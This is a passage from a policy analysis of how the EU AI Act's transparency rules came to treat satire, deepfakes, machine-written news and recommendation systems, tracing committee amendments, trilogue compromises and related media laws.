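The Council had replaced the Commission's free-expression exception with the category of evidently creative works, while the Parliament's mandate kept the exception. In the trilogue, the negotiators removed the exception, as the Council wanted, and required limited disclosure, as the Parliament wanted, so satirists got less than either institution had offered them.

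The loss matters most for work that is expressive without being evidently artistic. Suppose campaigners release a deadpan fake video in which an oil executive announces the end of drilling, and reveal the hoax a day later. Under the Commission's proposal, CULT's opinion or the Parliament's mandate, they could have argued that omitting the label was necessary because an immediate one would destroy the point, though they might well have lost given the executive's own rights. If they count as deployers under Article 50(4), they now owe an ordinary disclosure from the start unless they can show that the video was evidently satirical, which a hoax can't be if it is to work.

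Part of the clause survives in recital 134. According to the European Commission's *Recital 134*, compliance with the labelling duty "should not be interpreted as indicating" that the use of AI impedes freedom of expression or of the arts, particularly in evidently creative or satirical works. The wording is awkward, since nobody would take a label as proof that a film impedes free expression. The drafters probably meant that the duty should not restrict these freedoms. The recital keeps the safeguards for third parties, and its next sentence, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to limited disclosure for such works, but the recital does not create an exception. A broadcaster could still ask a court to interpret Article 50 in light of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but it would have to base its argument on the Charter itself.

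### Evident to whom?

The Act does not specify who must find a work evidently artistic. In practice the deployer decides first, when choosing a label. A national market surveillance authority may disagree, and a court may make the final decision. Regular viewers of a satirical programme will recognise its sketches as satire at once, but someone who has never seen it may not, and Article 50(4) does not specify which viewer's judgement applies.

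The word "evidently" is also in some tension with the definition of a deepfake, which covers only content that would falsely appear authentic. Content so absurd that nobody could believe it, such as a crude cartoon of the minister, is not a deepfake and needs no label from the deployer. Limited disclosure therefore applies where the image looks real but the surrounding work reveals the joke, as with the minister's synthetic face.

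The surrounding work is therefore very important, and clips shared online usually omit it. William Fry used this point to argue against the Council's full exemption. It cited Poe's law, an internet adage that some readers will mistake any parody of extreme views for the real thing unless the author's intent is clear. William Fry's example is a comedy show that doctors an interview to make President Biden appear to admit to being a Russian secret agent. Some people online would probably circulate the clip as news.

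Limited disclosure only partly answers this objection. An opening notice informs viewers of the programme, but is lost when a fan shares a short clip. The fan did not use an AI system to make the fake, and so has no duty to restore the notice. A small label in the corner of the screen would survive most cuts, and would probably harm a satirical sketch much less than a period drama. The provider's machine-readable mark may also survive, but it helps only if a platform reads it and tells viewers. For realistic fakes of living politicians, a label that stays on screen seems the better choice, even if the Act does not clearly require one.

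### The 2026 guidance

The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 had to distinguish fiction from deception. TechFinitive's *The EU AI Act could give creative AI a trust upgrade* illustrates the approach with two films. The first is a documentary about a political event that includes realistic street interviews with people who never existed. Viewers could believe they were hearing real members of the public, the kind of deception Article 50 is meant to prevent. The second is a comedy in which aliens laugh at humans for failing to take a clear photograph of a UFO. Viewers don't expect it to show an authentic event, so it would generally not count as a deepfake.

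Under this approach, a photorealistic portrait of an invented person can also be a deepfake. This is a broad reading of "existing persons", but it makes sense for the documentary, where the interviews mislead viewers about public opinion whether or not the people shown exist. It is harder to justify for drama. A series that fills a courtroom with AI-generated extras might need limited disclosure, even though viewers would not think the extras were real jurors.

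Broadcasters objected to the breadth of the draft guidelines in June 2026. The EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) describes a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy. The signatories were the EBU, which represents public broadcasters, and groups representing private broadcasters and advertising sales houses. They warned that the definition of a deepfake would lead to "systematic over-labelling of trusted media content" and asked for targeted changes. The concern is reasonable, even though broadcasters have an interest in fewer labels. If the same icon appears on a courtroom drama and on a forged interview with a minister, viewers will have less reason to pay attention to it.

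## News, editorial responsibility and media pluralism

CULT's members disagreed about how risky AI is in a newsroom. Marcel Kolaja, the rapporteur, wanted to classify as high-risk both systems that create or spread machine-generated news articles for news outlets and systems that recommend or rank audiovisual content. Dace Melbārde's amendment 117, which Parltrack dates to 1 April 2022, was a new recital describing it as "vital" that newsrooms deploy automation such as automatically written articles. Such uses were to count as minimal risk if there was editorial oversight.

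The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document how it works and design it for human oversight, while the provider of a minimal-risk system has none of these duties. If article generators had been classified as high-risk, a newspaper that built its own would have had to meet these requirements.

News does not fit well in the high-risk category. Most of the systems on the Commission's list affect a particular person's chances of getting something, such as a university place, a job or a loan, whereas a slanted article or ranking affects a whole audience, usually gradually. High-risk classification would also have let public authorities demand documentation and data about a newsroom's software, which is worrying in a country whose government already puts pressure on the press. But a system that ranks news for millions of people can influence what a country reads about an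 election, and no individual reader would be able to notice.

### How the high-risk proposals disappeared

The opinion the European Parliament published in June 2022 still describes Kolaja's plan in its justification. But amendments 64 to 71, which change the list of high-risk systems, cover telecommunications, education and employment, and none mentions the media. The justification was probably left over from an earlier stage, since a committee votes on the amendments but not on the rapporteur's introduction. The opinion does not record who removed the media entries or why.

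The amendments on news and recommendation systems were probably in the draft that Kolaja presented in March. Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists the amendments he tabled separately, and none concerns either subject. The numbering also fits, because Melbārde's amendments start at 54, which would leave the first 53 for the draft.

Amendment 38 in the adopted opinion may be another sign that CULT considered adding a high-risk area. The Commission had proposed that it could later add high-risk systems only in the areas "listed in points 1 to 8" of the annex. CULT deleted the reference to points 1 to 8, which would matter only if the list had a ninth area, and media and culture would have been an obvious candidate.

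CULT did not adopt Melbārde's position either. It left amendment 117 out of its opinion and listed exam-monitoring software as high-risk, although she had wanted the software treated as minimal risk.

### Disclosure by recommendation systems

CULT adopted a disclosure rule in Amendment 55, which covered AI systems that "recommend, disseminate and order news or creative and cultural content". Providers and users of these systems would have had to disclose the main parameters used to moderate content and personalise suggestions, in an easily accessible, clear and visible way. They would also have had to include a disclaimer, but the amendment does not specify what the disclaimer should say.

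The wording came almost entirely from Victor Negrescu, a Romanian Social Democrat. His amendment 243, in Parltrack's *57 Amendments of Victor NEGRESCU related to 2021/0106(COD)*, required disclosure of "the parameters". CULT narrowed this to the main parameters, which was sensible because a recommendation system may weigh thousands of signals and nobody would read a full list. Negrescu also wanted to include a call for an understandable explanation in recital 70, but CULT left that out.

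Negrescu seems to have supplied other parts of the opinion too. Like CULT's amendment 54, his amendment 242 exempts a "use" that forms part of an evidently artistic work and drops the exception for fighting crime. He is therefore a more likely direct source for the artistic exemption than Melbārde, whose versions kept the crime exception. His amendment 244 is nearly identical to CULT's paragraph on the timing and accessibility of notices, which Social Democrats had also tabled in the Legal Affairs Committee.

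Amendment 55 does not cover systems that generate news, although the announcement carried by IEU Monitoring also mentioned them. The opinion addressed AI-written articles only by extending the deepfake rule to text that would falsely appear authentic or truthful. It is unclear whether an accurate machine-written article would have met that test. If it did, the newspaper would have had to label the article even after an editor had checked every line.

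Disclosing the parameters could still have been useful, because readers cannot easily tell from a system's suggestions what it is meant to achieve. Many social media platforms rank posts by how likely a user is to comment, share or keep scrolling, while public broadcasters often want their systems to reach more varied audiences. But a service could have complied with amendment 55 by disclosing that it ranks news by clicks, so the rule would have done little for media pluralism unless readers or regulators acted on the information.

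### From "AI authors" to social media feeds

The lead committees' draft report of April 2022 went further than CULT on machine-written news. It used the term "AI authors" for systems that produce complex text, including news and opinion articles, from limited human input. Amendment 297, which also covered deepfake tools, would have made such systems high-risk if their text could pass as human work. The accompanying recital cited the potential for deception and "built-in biases or inaccuracies".

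This was close to one half of Kolaja's plan. He sat on one of the two committees, but the draft does not credit him. It was also incomplete, because the two rapporteurs wanted AI authors to meet transparency requirements too but did not add a rule on text to Article 52.

AI authors were no longer on the high-risk list when the Parliament adopted its mandate in June 2023. The mandate listed recommendation systems as high-risk only if very large social media platforms use them to recommend content posted by their users. This would not have covered the systems used on a broadcaster's streaming service or a newspaper's home page. Amendment 55 was not in the mandate either: the Parliament's column in the Council of the European Union's table of December 2023 has no paragraph on recommendation systems in this part of Article 52.

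The adopted Act contains neither the high-risk entry for social media nor a duty to disclose how news and culture are ranked. It treats systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, but that category depends on the system's purpose and would not normally include a newspaper's writing tool.

The Digital Services Act, which negotiators agreed in April 2022, before CULT voted, already filled part of the gap. It requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer an option that does not rely on profiling and assess risks to, among other things, media freedom and pluralism. Platforms here are services that spread content uploaded by others, so the rule generally does not cover publishers that rank their own articles or streaming services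 that rank films they have licensed.

| Who ranks the content | CULT's amendment 55 | Parliament's mandate | Digital Services Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newspaper ranking its own articles | Disclose main parameters | No specific duty | Generally not covered |
| Streaming service ranking licensed films | Disclose main parameters | No specific duty | Generally not covered |
| Medium-sized platform for users' videos | Disclose main parameters for news and culture | No specific duty | Main parameters in terms and conditions |
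| Very large social media platform | Disclose main parameters for news and culture | High-risk system | Main parameters, an option without profiling, and risk assessments |

For large platforms, CULT's rule would mainly have made the information more visible, since few people read terms and conditions. The rule was mainly new in covering publishers, broadcasters and streaming services. The largest social networks probably matter more for pluralism, and the Digital Services Act's rules for them go well beyond amendment 55.

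### The rule on public-interest text

Article 50(4) of the adopted Act covers machine-written news through a separate duty to disclose AI-generated or AI-manipulated text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". An article about a hospital closure would normally qualify, but a private email or a short story would not. Unlike CULT's amendment 53, the duty does not depend on whether the text could deceive anyone.

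The exception for edited text applies only if the text has undergone human review or editorial control, and a person or company has editorial responsibility for the publication. A second exception covers uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.

Neither institution had asked for this rule, since the governments had left text out and the Parliament had covered it only as a form of deepfake. Both the rule and the editorial exception appear without attribution in the draft agreement column of the Council of the European Union's table. They look like a compromise that gave the Parliament a duty for text but kept it narrow for the governments. In the marked-up draft, the editorial exception replaces the Commission's old clause on freedom of expression.

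The exception resembles Melbārde's amendment 117, because both make human editorial oversight the reason for lighter treatment. But the resemblance is poor evidence that her amendment influenced the exception, because CULT had not adopted the amendment and the idea is obvious to anyone who wants to protect newspapers.

The negotiators also tightened the exception at the last moment. An earlier version applied if someone "is liable or holds editorial responsibility" for the publication, but the correction of 1 December 2023 removed "is liable or". Without that change, the exception could have covered almost anyone who publishes a text, including the owner of a website that mass-produces unedited articles, because they can all be liable for what they publish.

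### One election report, checked and unchecked

A regional newspaper might use a language model to draft a report on a mayoral election from the official count. An editor checks the figures against that count, corrects a candidate's name and approves the article. If the newspaper holds editorial responsibility for the article, it does not have to tell readers that AI wrote the draft.

Two hours later the final count arrives. The system rewrites the article and publishes the new version without anyone reading it. The newspaper is still editorially responsible, but nobody has reviewed the new text, so it should carry a disclosure from the moment it goes online, even if the new figures are right.

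The newspaper could argue that it exercised "editorial control" by choosing the data source, writing the system's instructions and deciding which elections to cover. The Act defines neither "human review" nor "editorial control", but it joins them with "or", which suggests that they differ. Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* describes human review as a limited check in which a person approves or rejects AI output against factual or legal benchmarks, such as copyright and defamation. It describes editorial control as involving a different degree of intervention.

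The newspaper's objection seems weak. The Act requires that "the AI-generated content has undergone a process" of review or control, and instructions written last month are not a process that tonight's article has undergone. A harder case is an automated check, designed by editors, that blocks any article whose vote totals do not add up. An article that passes has been checked, but not by a human, and the Act puts the word "human" only before "review", which leaves it unclear whether control must be human too.

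The editorial exception applies only to text. If the newspaper illustrates the report with a realistic AI-generated picture of the winner celebrating, it must label the picture as a deepfake, even if the editor-in-chief approved it.

### Similar words in the Media Freedom Act

The European Media Freedom Act, on which CULT led the Parliament's work, uses almost the same phrase, "human review or editorial control", for a different purpose. Article 18 lets media companies declare to very large platforms that they meet certain standards, including that they do not provide AI-generated content without subjecting it to such review or control. A platform that wants to restrict a recognised media company's content for breaching the platform's terms must then normally give its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply.

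The AI Act lets a newspaper publish an AI-generated election report that no editor has read, as long as it discloses that AI generated it. But a newspaper that regularly published unread AI articles could no longer truthfully make the declaration required by Article 18 of the Media Freedom Act, even if it labelled them all. The Media Freedom Act also requires the company to declare that it is editorially independent and answers to a regulator or a recognised system of self-regulation. Article 50(4) of the AI Act has no such requirement, so a partisan website with a named editor can use the exception to the disclosure rule, just as a national newspaper can.

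The shared phrase does not establish that CULT wrote the exception in Article 50(4). The wording was in the AI Act's draft agreement by 1 December 2023, two weeks before negotiators reached a deal on the Media Freedom Act. But negotiators were working on both laws that autumn, and the drafters of either could have taken the phrase from an earlier draft of the other. The overlap does show that lawmakers thought about newsroom AI in similar terms.

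### Whether readers learn enough

For publishers, the main argument for the exception is that readers already have someone to hold to account. If an editor has checked an article and the newspaper takes responsibility for it, it matters little that software produced the first draft, just as nobody expects a notice about a spellchecker or a news agency's template. A label could also make readers distrust a carefully checked article as much as an unedited one. The exception also gives newsrooms a reason to check AI text, because checking lets them leave the label off.

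Critics think this arrangement gives readers too little. *AI-generated journalism* (October 2024) compares the Act's transparency rules with a representative survey of the Dutch population. It argues that Article 50 leaves many uncertainties and risks doing too little to protect people from manipulation or to help them protect themselves. On this view, accuracy is only part of the issue, because people who want to avoid machine-written news, or to read it more sceptically, cannot do so if edited articles carry no notice.

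The exception also depends on editorial checks that readers cannot see. An article can go unlabelled after a thorough check or a ten-second glance, and the Act sets no minimum standard. To tell the two apart, an authority would have to ask for a newsroom's internal records, which would again raise the problem of state oversight of the press. The MJRC's *AI Transparency Project Description* (2026), a study plan from a media and journalism research centre, notes that the rule ties disclosure to how a news organisation arranges its editorial oversight and responsibility. The study will follow how European newsrooms interpret the rule during its first year, what safeguards they describe and what they tell their audiences.

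The publishers seem to have the better argument for reports of election results, because an editor can check every figure. Their argument is weaker for analysis and opinion, where an editor can confirm each fact and still miss the model's influence on which facts were included. If twenty newspapers draft their commentary with the same model, each article may pass review while the range of views across them narrows. An ordinary label would not prevent this, but it would at least let readers and researchers see how much of the coverage was first drafted with AI.

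In a joint letter to the Culture Committee in March 2026, the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance (ECSA) and other groups warned that using AI in newsrooms without human control and review harms public trust and lowers editorial standards. They asked that digital platforms be required to label AI-generated output, because the AI Act's labelling duties apply only to providers and deployers. This would help when a website ignores the law and its articles spread through social media. But platforms would need a reliable way to recognise AI-written text. Unless the new duty also covered edited journalism, they would also need to know whether an editor had reviewed the text.

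### Media pluralism in the 2026 opinion

CULT raised media pluralism again in 2026, in its opinion on the law amending the AI Act. In one amendment, it added to a recital that AI in education and the cultural and creative sectors might raise considerations linked to "cultural expression and media pluralism", and asked for particular attention to these sectors when authorities apply the Act.

The only specific safeguards in that passage concern education: teachers' autonomy, learners' privacy and avoiding dependence on one company's products. It does not mention newsrooms or recommendation systems. The lead committees' report includes CULT's opinion as an annex, but this is routine and does not mean the committees accepted CULT's amendments. The recital was much weaker than amendment 55 because it would not have obliged any news service to disclose how it ranks its stories.
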